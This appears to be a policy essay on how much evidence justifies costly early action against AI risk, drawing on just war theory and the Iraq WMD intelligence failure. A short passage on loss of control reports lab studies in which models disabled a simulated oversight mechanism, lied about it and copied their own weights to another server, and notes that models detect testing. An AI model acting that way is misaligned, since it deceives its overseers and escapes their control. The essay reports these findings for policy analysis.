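# Evidence thresholds for costly action against harms that have not yet occurred

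## The decision to act before any harm, and the two ways it can be wrong

Governments mostly regulate a danger after it has hurt someone. A bridge collapses or a drug injures patients, investigators find the cause, and new rules follow. In early action, a society takes a costly step against a harm before it has ever occurred. The evidence threshold for early action is how strong the evidence, or how high the probability, must be to justify that step. Lawyers, philosophers, intelligence analysts and economists have long argued about what the threshold should be for war, disease and environmental damage. Legislatures now face the same question about artificial intelligence.

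For some harms, conclusive proof comes only with the disaster, when it is too late to act on it. But acting without proof has also caused disasters, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

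Evidence about AI can become outdated before it is published. Work on the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. They included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio (2025) added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written, and that policymakers would often have to weigh imminent advances without much scientific evidence.

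The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma and calls it "serious but not insurmountable". The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had no such restriction, and at the launch he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That answers the threshold question, but it needs a supporting argument, because acting before any harm can also be a mistake.

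### The two errors

A decision to act early or wait has four possible outcomes, depending on which is chosen and whether the harm would have come without action. Two of these outcomes are errors. Acting early against a harm that would not have come is a false alarm, and failing to act against one that does come is a missed harm.

| | The harm would have come | The harm would not have come |
|---|---|---|
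| **Society acts early** | Less harm or none, if the action works | False alarm: society pays and gains nothing |
| **Society waits** | Missed harm | No loss |

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, of which 10 are real and 90 are false, and its analysts grade the evidence behind each. With a high threshold, it might act on 4 real warnings and 2 false ones, which leaves 6 missed harms and 2 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it might act on 9 real warnings and 30 false ones, which leaves 1 missed harm and 30 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but any imperfect grading produces the same pattern. The government can reduce both errors at once only by improving the evidence, so that the grades better separate real warnings from false ones.

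The number of errors also isn't enough to determine where the threshold should go, because errors differ in severity. Thirty false alarms are a nuisance if each one means some paperwork for a company, but appalling if each one starts a war. Likewise, a country might recover from a missed harm or be destroyed by it.

Early action also tends to hide whether it was needed. If a society stops a project it considers dangerous and no catastrophe follows, it cannot tell which outcome in the top row occurred. An invading army can search for the weapons it came for, but nobody can search for the catastrophe that an AI system would have caused if a company had been allowed to build it. People who paid for the precaution will suspect a false alarm, while people who urged it will count it a success.

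Demanding proof before acting can amount, in practice, to relying on a disaster to prompt action. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses the view that a ban on powerful AI would most likely come about through a serious accident, much as accidents at nuclear power stations turned opinion against nuclear power. Vredenburgh thinks an accident is more likely to lead to a ban than calm reflection by politicians, but finds little comfort in this. The accident would have to be severe enough to move legislators but still leave humanity intact. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would also be using its victims as a means to protect everyone else.

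### What catastrophic AI risk covers

The term "catastrophic AI risk" covers three different claims: that people will use AI to kill on a large scale, that humans will lose control of AI systems, and that humans will gradually lose influence over society. Evidence for one claim often does not support the others.

California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), precisely defines catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful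 human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Some people who warn about AI have human extinction in mind, which is a much larger harm, and an argument that establishes a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it does not by itself establish a risk of extinction.

Mass-casualty misuse has the most ordinary mechanism. Part of it has been observed, since criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies also released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than detecting a danger. A mass-casualty attack remains a projection. The United Nations panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but says scientists poorly understand the extent of the danger and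 the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine oversight, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage. Laboratory studies mostly concern the first two. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

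These behaviours were observed in contrived settings. The projection is that deployed systems would also show them, in combination and over long periods. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence dated from before December 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. Experts still disagree widely, with some considering the scenario implausible and others thinking it could end in human extinction.

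Gradual loss of human influence involves no single incident, so the California definition leaves it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that as AI takes over more of the work of running economies and institutions, people could lose influence over those systems even without a sudden technical leap or a hostile AI. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, compares this kind of risk to a financial crisis. Banks ran down their reserves for decades, and the system kept absorbing shocks until it reached a tipping point. Earlier small failures gave no warning because other banks covered them.

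The evidence here is the thinnest. There are early signs that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and that people accept AI output without enough scrutiny, but these effects fall far short of an irreversible loss of collective control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Believers can correctly reply that a slow process would look this unremarkable before reaching a tipping point, but things would also look this way if nothing were wrong.

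### Six measures, from cheap to ruinous

Acting early on AI can mean anything from requiring a company to publish a document to bombing a data centre. Evidence that would justify the first would not justify the second, so each measure needs its own evidence threshold.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Can a government undo it? | Does it physically harm anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | A few large developers | Yes, though published information stays public | No |
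| Compulsory testing | Developers, and taxpayers if the state does the testing | Yes | No |
| Licensing | Developers, new competitors, and customers who wait | Yes in law; agencies and licence holders may resist | No |
| Temporary halt | The AI industry, its investors, and people who would have benefited | Training can restart; lost time does not come back | Not directly; delayed medical advances could cost lives |
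| Lasting ban | The same groups, and later generations | Yes in law; harder once skills and supply chains have gone | Not directly; the benefits lost grow with time |
| Sabotage or force abroad | People in the target country, and the attacker's own people if the target retaliates | No, where people die or war follows | Possibly with sabotage, very probably with force |

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, a disclosure law for AI developers, in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that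 the law affects roughly five to eight companies. Three of the four kinds of incident it defines begin with harm already done. The fourth, which can require a report before any harm occurs, is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Proposals for compulsory testing and licensing were both before the US Congress in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to obtain a licence before each release. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.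 A mistaken testing rule mainly causes expense and delay, but a mistaken licensing rule can also keep out firms, which then never grow large enough to object.

A halt is a binding stop on training more capable frontier AI, and it may be temporary or open-ended. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE draft would instead let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost at once, while most of the draft's other provisions would take 18 months to start.

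A halt would harm many people outside the companies. AI tools already help radiologists find breast cancer earlier, and a halt that delayed the next such tool would hurt patients whom nobody could identify. A lasting ban would continue that harm indefinitely. It would also require deciding what to do about a country that refuses to join, which can lead to the last measure on the list.

Sabotage or force against another country's AI projects differs in kind from the five measures above because it falls on foreigners, and may kill some of them. Unlike most people affected by the other measures, they do not live under the government that acts, and cannot sue, lobby or vote to stop it.

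### Why preventive war is the comparison

A preemptive attack is meant to stop an attack that is about to happen, such as one by an army already massing at the border. A preventive attack is meant to stop a possible later attack, such as one by a state that might have a dangerous weapon in ten years. The distinction also applies to other kinds of harm, and most proposed early action on AI is preventive. Preventive war is the best-documented case of governments accepting heavy losses to stop a threat that had not materialised. Leaders gave their reasons in public, intelligence agencies wrote down formal estimates, and investigators later compared some of those estimates with what they found. Comparing preventive war with early action on AI concerns how people reason from incomplete evidence, and does not imply that a disclosure rule is morally equivalent to an invasion. The record of preventive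 wars will contain more known false alarms than known successes, because a war over weapons that did not exist leaves a visible error, while a threat successfully prevented leaves little evidence.

Judging a particular measure means taking several questions in order. Just war doctrine comes first, because it can forbid an act however likely the harm is. Next come the quality of the evidence, where the failure over Iraq's weapons shows what to look for, and the forecasts, where the forecasters' past record shows how far to correct their numbers. Only then is it worth calculating how likely the harm must be to justify acting, or choosing a rule for cases where no probability estimate is reliable. For a measure that passes to work in practice, its supporters should name in advance the findings that would trigger it and decide who will judge whether those findings have been made. A halt to frontier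 AI development is the hardest case, since each side can describe the other's policy as the catastrophic mistake.

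## Applying the tests of just war doctrine

Just war doctrine is a centuries-old Western tradition of thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A state needs a just cause, proper authority and a right intention. War must also be its last resort, and it must be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does must not outweigh the harm it prevents. Everyone except pacifists accepts self-defence against an armed attack as a just cause. First strikes are harder to judge because the attack they are meant to prevent has not happened yet, and lawyers and philosophers have argued about them for at least four hundred years.

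### How the rule on first strikes developed

In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius denied that fear of a neighbour's growing strength justifies war, in a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*. He required a state to be sure, "with a moral Certainty", that the neighbour has both enough forces and "a full Intention to injure us". Moral certainty is the confidence a careful person would want before doing something grave, though it falls short of mathematical proof. In his chapter on self-defence, *Defense of Person and Property*, Grotius also required the danger to be "present and real".

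The best-known test, the Caroline test, comes from a raid near Niagara. In 1837 British troops crossed into American waters at night and sank the Caroline, a steamer supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq* (Ackerman, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes the letters that followed. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1842 that such an intrusion required a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". In 1841 he had written that the force used must stay within the limits of that necessity. These two requirements make up the test. According to *The Merits of the Case*, scholars still dispute whether the raid itself met it.

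Unlike Grotius, Webster required that a state have no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A state that was morally certain of an attack next year could still have both, so it would fail the Caroline test.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 tightened the rule again by barring member states from using force against one another, though Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, those words require a state to wait until it is attacked. Some lawyers think Article 51 left the older, broader customary right intact, since otherwise the law would protect an aggressor's chance to strike first. Ackerman concludes that, on this second reading, a first strike must still meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality.

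When President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba in 1962 to stop deliveries of Soviet missiles, his lawyers could have read Article 51 broadly and claimed self-defence, but they did not. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later explained that if a threatening deployment counted as an armed attack, each nation would decide for itself when it could use force, and nobody else could review the decision or even criticise it intelligently.

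Forty years later the Bush administration took the opposite course. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002 proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who hide their weapons and strike without warning. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) gives the administration's two main reasons. The first was that unbalanced dictators could secretly hand weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, so containment would fail. The second was that misjudging when an attack was coming could be catastrophic. As Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, put it, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud."

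The argument for relaxing the imminence condition is serious. The condition suited a world in which armies had to gather before they attacked, and a government that waits for a visible sign of attack may never see one. Many people who want early action on AI reason in the same way.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, replies that the administration was claiming a right to preventive war under the more respectable name of preemption. He agrees with the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan that it had rejected the idea of imminence rather than revised it. Vice President Dick Cheney came close to admitting this in October 2003, when he scornfully asked since when terrorists and tyrants had politely announced their intentions. Whether the change was a mistake depends on the purpose of the imminence condition.

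### Imminence as a stand-in for evidence

McMahan points out that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against a blow that has already landed. An attack in progress matters partly because it is strong evidence of further harm. That evidence is imperfect, since the attacker may repent or suddenly fall ill. Evidence of an attack further in the future can sometimes be stronger.

McMahan illustrates this with the Paralysis Case. You have an illness that will leave you temporarily paralysed in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining the plan to a confederate and find it worked out in his diary. The police don't believe you because your enemy, a former psychiatrist, has persuaded them that you are delusional. Only one hospital can keep you alive, so you can't hide. No attack is imminent, yet McMahan thinks you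 may kill your enemy now if nothing else will save you.

Ordinary law would forbid this because it expects people to go to the police when they have time. Besides supplying evidence, imminence therefore shows that the usual protection cannot arrive soon enough. In the Paralysis Case, that protection has failed for a different reason.

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, goes further and derives the requirement of urgency from the limits of human knowledge. People make mistakes about the future, and waiting usually gives them a chance to find those mistakes. The further in the future an attack is, the stronger the evidence must be to justify acting now. Someone with perfect foresight would learn nothing by waiting and could act years ahead. For everyone else, Dipert considers the demand for a "present" danger a wise rule of thumb.

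Dipert also gives a rough formula in which the justification for going to war rises with the probability of a surprise attack, the harm it would do, and the danger of waiting. Each must also exceed a minimum, so an enormous harm cannot make up for a negligible probability, and even a likely and terrible attack does not justify striking now if striking next year would work as well. For Dipert, greater harm does little to lower the required certainty. A state facing total destruction needs "slightly less" certainty than one that stands to lose a city, and evidence that an attack is "somewhat likely" never justifies a preventive war.

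Dipert requires a state to have both strong evidence and good reason to trust its own judgement, a second condition that governments often overlook. The state should be able to show that its past conclusions about other states' intentions and weapons, drawn from the same kinds of source, were usually right. A sincere government with many reports can still fail this condition.

Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, tests the imminence condition with two hypothetical cases. In one, a state learns of a 5% chance of an attack in three days, and in the other, a 95% chance of an attack in ten years. In both, the state can defend itself successfully only if it strikes immediately. Most people will find the distant threat the better reason to strike, and Vergara concludes that the line between preemption and prevention should depend on certainty instead of timing.

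The comparison shows that a date has no moral importance by itself, but it assumes a forecast that no government has ever had good grounds to make. McMahan suggests looking through last year's newspapers and counting how many predictions about the behaviour of states came true. Tanks at a border are much easier to verify than a ten-year forecast, and a government that wants a war would find them harder to invent. In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, the philosopher Steven Lee draws on a substitute test from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein that keeps some of this advantage. Dinstein asks whether the opponent has started on an apparently irrevocable course towards an attack. Observers can check this without knowing the date of the attack.

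McMahan and Dipert are right that imminence stands in for other things. A government that drops the imminence requirement should therefore have to produce better evidence of other kinds. The Bush administration dropped it but asked for less evidence as the threat grew.

### What the target has done

Even good evidence may not be enough to justify acting against a harm that has not yet occurred. In McMahan's Future Killer Case, scientists discover a rare combination of genes whose carriers have a greater than 99% chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. Doctors find it in a five-year-old boy who torments animals and bullies other children but has committed no crime. The evidence against him is better than the evidence against most people in prison. The question is whether the state may lock him up for life.

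Some people will reluctantly agree to lock the boy up. McMahan argues that even they will hesitate to call this punishment, and will look for a word such as "quarantine". A state may quarantine someone, whatever they have done, because protecting others makes it overwhelmingly necessary, but it may punish only someone who is liable, meaning they have done something that removes their moral protection. The boy isn't liable, so locking him up would wrong him even if it were the right decision. The state would owe him compensation that it does not owe a convicted murderer, and might have to go to great lengths to give him a happy life.

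Preventive war raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The soldiers it kills have not attacked anyone, and the philosopher Michael Walzer describes them as "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". Most of them don't know what, if anything, their leaders are planning. Some would have left the army before any attack took place. McMahan accepts that volunteers may share some responsibility for an unjust attack their government is planning, but thinks conscripts share very little.

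He does allow exceptions. In the clearest one, the target has already committed an offence that falls short of an attack. A violent husband is holding his wife captive and will leave in two days for a year of military service abroad. She reasonably believes that he may kill her before he goes. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, and the attack she fears is not imminent. But the captivity makes him liable to defensive force, and the captivity and the threat to her life together make killing him proportionate.

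If the husband's only offence were cheating on his taxes, that would not give his wife a right to kill him. McMahan thinks an offence is enough if it can itself justify some defensive action, is evidence of the future attack, and helps to make that attack possible. If Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have broken the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War, and the weapons would have been both evidence of a threat and the means of carrying it out. McMahan believes that this could have made Iraq liable to preventive action. He makes a similar argument about Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships before the 1967 war.

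McMahan extends liability to people who have begun carrying out a plan to attack. He cites Iraq's construction of the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981 before it was finished, as an example. More controversially, he extends liability to someone who has only formed a firm intention to kill. But he concedes that no instrument can detect intentions, and that a government's intentions are much harder to read than one person's.

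Dipert rejects the comparison with punishment. He argues that no enemy deserves to be attacked, and that war is justified by a threat to the nation's existence. This explains well why a state must stop fighting once the threat has gone. But it also implies that the boy would have no complaint if the evidence were good enough, and most people think he would have a serious one. Liability therefore matters separately from evidence. Acting against someone who isn't liable can still be justified, but the necessity must be much greater, especially when acting means killing.

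### A permission open to every state

A government that claims a right to wage preventive war cannot easily deny the same right to others. McMahan recalls that the Bush administration's main claims against Iraq were that it had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought an aggressive war and was making threats. Critics quickly pointed out that all of this was also true of the United States. Citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just, so even a carefully worded rule permitting preventive war would lead to wars that should not happen. Walzer made this objection in 1977.

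David Luban, another philosopher, feared that a "green light" for preventive war would make wars "frequent and too routine", but he accepted an exception for serious threats from rogue states. Luban (2016), the Russian translation of an essay he published in 2004, excludes threats to a country's rising standard of living and threats whose gravity has nothing to do with the target's intentional acts. He argues that without these limits the doctrine would justify too many wars. Henry Shue (2005) thought that Luban had still largely defended the Bush policy, and asked whether that policy made the world safer or more dangerous for the United States.

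Lee identifies three ways one preventive war can lead to others. It sets a precedent, so the next government to start one meets less condemnation. It gives a pretext to governments that want a war for other reasons. And it weakens deterrence, which works only if a state that doesn't attack can expect not to be attacked. If two states each fear a surprise attack by the other, both have a reason to strike first.

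*The "Bush doctrine"* reasonably objects that the UN Charter aims to reduce international violence to zero, even when using force might prevent much greater harm. A ban on force also harms people, though nobody can identify them in advance.

Dipert tried to test the matter with computer simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or attack. Attacking scores higher in any single round, but both players do better over time if they cooperate. Some players used versions of tit-for-tat, which means copying the opponent's last move. Others also attacked preventively, striking first in 10% to 90% of the cases when the opponent was about to attack, with 1% to 20% false alarms. Dipert repeated each match of 500 to 1,000 rounds up to ten times and averaged the results.

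The preventive players often did better than those who only retaliated. With some settings, prevention also led to less total destruction across both sides than any similar strategy of retaliation. But total destruction increased when mistaken attacks rose much above 10%, even if one side kept its advantage.

The simulations refute the claim that a general permission must always produce more destruction, but they establish little else. Dipert says that the 10% figure was highly sensitive to the payoffs and other settings he chose. His program also gave the preventive player information about what the opponent was about to do, which governments lack. The model had only two players, so no third country could learn from the precedent, and neither player used prevention as a pretext. It therefore leaves out two of the three dangers that Lee describes.

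Rules may not affect decisions about war at all. *Striking First* (2003) finds no known case in which international law stopped a government from starting a war it had decided on, and suggests that governments mostly use the law to justify their wars afterwards. If so, a ban prevents fewer wars than Luban hopes. But governments that want a legal justification will also use any permission in the rules as a pretext, which is Lee's worry.

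A compromise would permit preventive war only under strict conditions. Lee doubts that it would work, because rules often succeed by drawing a line that everyone can see, as "Do not strike first" does. If the rule allowed a first strike when the threat was grave and the evidence strong, the people most likely to be biased would decide whether those conditions were met.

### Last resort and proportionality

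*A more secure world*, the 2004 report of a United Nations high-level panel, proposed five tests for the Security Council to apply before authorising force. They cover the seriousness of the threat, the purpose of the action, last resort, proportional means and the balance of consequences, which includes a reasonable chance of success. Last resort and proportionality pose the most difficulty for preventive action.

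Lee thinks that a preventive war can hardly ever be a last resort, because a state that expects an attack at some indefinite time in the future can still negotiate, find allies or strengthen its deterrent. Dipert answers with the example of a state whose enemy will obtain a devastating weapon in a week, but whose ability to stop the enemy will largely disappear tomorrow. If the state waits until the last moment before it is in danger, it will have waited too long. Dipert would drop the last resort condition altogether.

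For last resort, the UN panel asked whether a government had explored every non-military option and had reasonable grounds for believing that those options would fail. A state seems able to meet that condition before the final moment and without trying every option in turn. But it must show why the alternatives would fail, and if it claims that the chance to act is about to disappear, it needs evidence for that just as much as for its claim about the threat.

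Alternatives to war can also do harm, so a measure need not be tried before war simply because it is nonviolent. *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (2003), which appeared just before the invasion of Iraq, recommends containing possible threats, because a state that tries to eliminate every one commits itself to endless wars. It also acknowledges that the sanctions used to contain Iraq mostly hurt innocent Iraqis.

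To judge proportionality, a government must weigh the harm it will certainly cause against harm that may never happen, discounted by its probability. Preventive war usually does badly in this comparison. Lee observes that if the danger lies in the intentions of a country's leaders, removing it probably means removing the leaders. That requires a war of conquest, which does far more harm than destroying a few weapons. McMahan adds that the limit on proportionate harm is stricter when the people harmed have little or no liability.

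### What carries over to AI

Stopping a training run does not directly kill anyone, and governments often restrain people who have done nothing wrong. Health officials quarantine travellers who may be infectious. Drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe, even if the manufacturer is honest. These restrictions can be fair even when nobody is liable in McMahan's sense. Disclosure rules, compulsory testing and licensing for AI are restrictions of the same kind. A temporary halt is too, though it fits less easily.

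As with quarantine, a government that restrains the innocent should choose the least harmful measure that will work, and may owe them something in return. A company that followed every rule and then lost an expensive training run because of a halt would have a claim, though a much weaker one than the boy's, since losing revenue is far less serious than losing a lifetime of freedom. Patients harmed by the delay aren't liable either, but the government could not compensate them because it could not identify them.

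AI developers also differ from soldiers who know nothing of their leaders' plans, because developers choose to build the system. If a training run exposes the public to a serious and unjustified risk, the company running it bears some responsibility, even if it intends no harm. But people usually disagree about whether the run is that dangerous, so an appeal to liability cannot replace evidence of the danger.

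McMahan's point about initial offences applies to companies too. A company that hides alarming test results from a regulator, or continues training in defiance of a lawful order, gives evidence of danger and makes the danger harder to stop, whereas one that files its accounts late does neither. Besides collecting information, disclosure and testing laws therefore define in advance the kind of wrongdoing that could justify a harsher measure later, so that a government doesn't have to rely only on predictions about what a company might build.

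The liability bar applies in full again to sabotage or a strike against a foreign data centre, because people may die in the attack or in a war that follows. The attack would probably kill engineers, guards and cleaners, even if the danger came from the AI system's own behaviour.

An attacker would also have trouble naming an enemy who intends harm. A state preparing an AI-assisted biological attack could meet Grotius's requirement of a full intention to injure, but a state that might lose control of an AI system by accident has no such intention and could be the first victim. Luban excludes threats unconnected with the target's intentional acts, which would rule out a preventive war over that kind of accident. If humans lose influence gradually, there may be no single actor to accuse.

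Supporters of force can still answer that the stakes are large enough to override the protection of innocent people. McMahan allows for this when the consequences of holding back, considered impartially, would be disastrous, and human extinction would qualify. But he requires strong evidence that the disaster will happen, and Dipert would also ask for a record of sound judgement. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a record of correctly predicting one. Forecasters have records only on smaller questions. Those records may be enough to justify a testing rule, but they cannot provide the near-certainty that both philosophers demand before a state kills people who have not attacked anyone.

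Last resort also applies differently to different measures. A government need not exhaust the alternatives before requiring a company to publish its safety plan, but if it wants a halt, it should explain why testing and licensing would not be enough. It may have a good explanation. For instance, if a company releases a model's weights to the public, nobody can recall them, so the chance to act could pass well before any harm appears. This is the danger in waiting from Dipert's formula, and the government must show that it exists for the particular system it wants to stop.

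### Emergency powers and the general-rule objection

The objection to a general permission for preventive war may seem irrelevant to the emergency halting orders in the draft SAFE AI Act, because no state is attacking another. A company that receives an order can go to court, but it cannot respond with a military attack on the Commerce Department. Companies and regulators have no close equivalent to the fear of surprise attack that makes rival states dangerous to each other.

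*Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* gives a deeper reason for treating the two cases differently. It argues that the line between preemption and prevention would be clear if a threatened state could take its fears to a fair and effective authority. The state would report distant threats and use force itself only when there was no time to turn to that authority. International institutions, the article explains, are far too weak for this. But many countries have working courts and regulators, so a domestic power to act early can operate under supervision that preventive war has never had.

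The problems of precedent and pretext remain. An official who has halted one model on thin evidence will find it easier to halt the next. A government could also cite safety when it uses an emergency order to punish a company whose owners criticise it or to help a competitor it prefers. Outsiders could find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason, since the evidence may be secret or highly technical. Chayes's objection to stretching Article 51 therefore also applies to domestic law. If the law lets a minister act whenever he or she sees a catastrophic risk, a court has very little to review.

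Dipert proposes a test that a legislature could use when it writes such a power. The legislature would describe the evidence, the size of the threat and the urgency in general terms, then consider what would happen if every government acted whenever it faced those circumstances. The result looks tolerable for an order that stops one training run for 30 days after a developer has concealed a failed safety test, even allowing for some false alarms and dishonest ministers. It looks much worse for an open-ended power to close any AI project that officials consider dangerous.

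Lee's preference for visible lines supports the narrower version. Inspectors can more easily establish whether a company concealed a test result, or trained a model without a required licence, than whether the model threatens humanity. A narrow power would miss some dangers, including those from companies that have obeyed every rule. To cover those dangers, a legislature would have to give officials more discretion, which would also give them more opportunity for abuse.

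The objection regains most of its force when governments act across borders. If one government claims a right to disable foreign AI projects it considers dangerous, its rivals can claim the same right against its companies. Lee's point about deterrence would then apply directly. A country that expects sabotage however carefully it behaves has less reason to be careful. It also has a strong reason to hide its data centres from inspectors who might have found no danger.

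## Checking the evidence against the failure over Iraq's weapons

Dipert would let a government act on its evidence for war only if its earlier judgements of the same kind had usually been right. The United States checked its judgement about Iraq only after the invasion. In October 2002 its intelligence agencies assessed Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement. Nearly all the estimate's main conclusions were wrong. Investigators later obtained the files behind it, so anyone can now follow the reasoning from the raw reports to the final wording.

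Three American inquiries did most of this work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people for its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and tried to ignore post-war discoveries until they had finished with the pre-war material. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, former intelligence officers whom the CIA had hired to review its work, published *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* in 2005. The WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed, published its *Case Study* of Iraq the same year, drawing partly on Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence. In a letter to Bush quoted by the Arms Control Association, the commission said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

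A wrong answer doesn't prove bad reasoning, because, as the Senate committee points out, an analyst can be completely wrong after meticulous work or completely right after careless work. The inquiries are useful because they identify faults that someone could have noticed in 2002, without knowing how the search for weapons would end.

### What the agencies claimed

| Judgement in October 2002 | Main support | What investigators found after the invasion |
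|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Attempts to buy aluminium tubes | The programme ended in 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them | One informant | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and had no mobile factories |
| Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents and was making more | Gaps in Iraq's accounts, and satellite pictures of lorries | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 and did not resume production |
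| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit | Missile tests | Correct |

The agencies had "high confidence" in the chemical and biological judgements and "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Yet CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) gives the size of the chemical stockpile in the same sentence where it acknowledges that the agencies had little specific information about it.

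### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Such tubes can be used as casings for small artillery rockets or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium at high speed to enrich it for a bomb.

The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets. But the Army's specialists on conventional weapons called the rocket explanation "highly unlikely", which made the CIA more confident.

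The Army specialists were wrong about something they could have looked up. The tubes had the same alloy and the same measurements in every dimension as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had published the measurements in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they hadn't known them. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused in September 2002 on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

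All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. Comparing how well each explanation fitted the details would have been a better test. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department noted that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. The rocket explanation didn't fit every detail either. Iraq kept trying to import high-specification tubes while accepting lower-quality ones made at home. Post-war investigators attributed this largely to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of their superiors. Even so, the evidence available in 2002 favoured rockets.

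The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it relied on evidence other than the tubes. This included a report, which turned out to come from forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The CIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. The estimate therefore presented two incompatible arguments as agreement, each lacking the main evidence for the other.

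### Curveball and the lorries

The claim about mobile biological weapons factories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his information to the US Defense Department but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the department circulated almost 100 reports from him. The officials responsible did not try to check his story, because they considered themselves a "conduit" and thought judging his credibility was the analysts' job.

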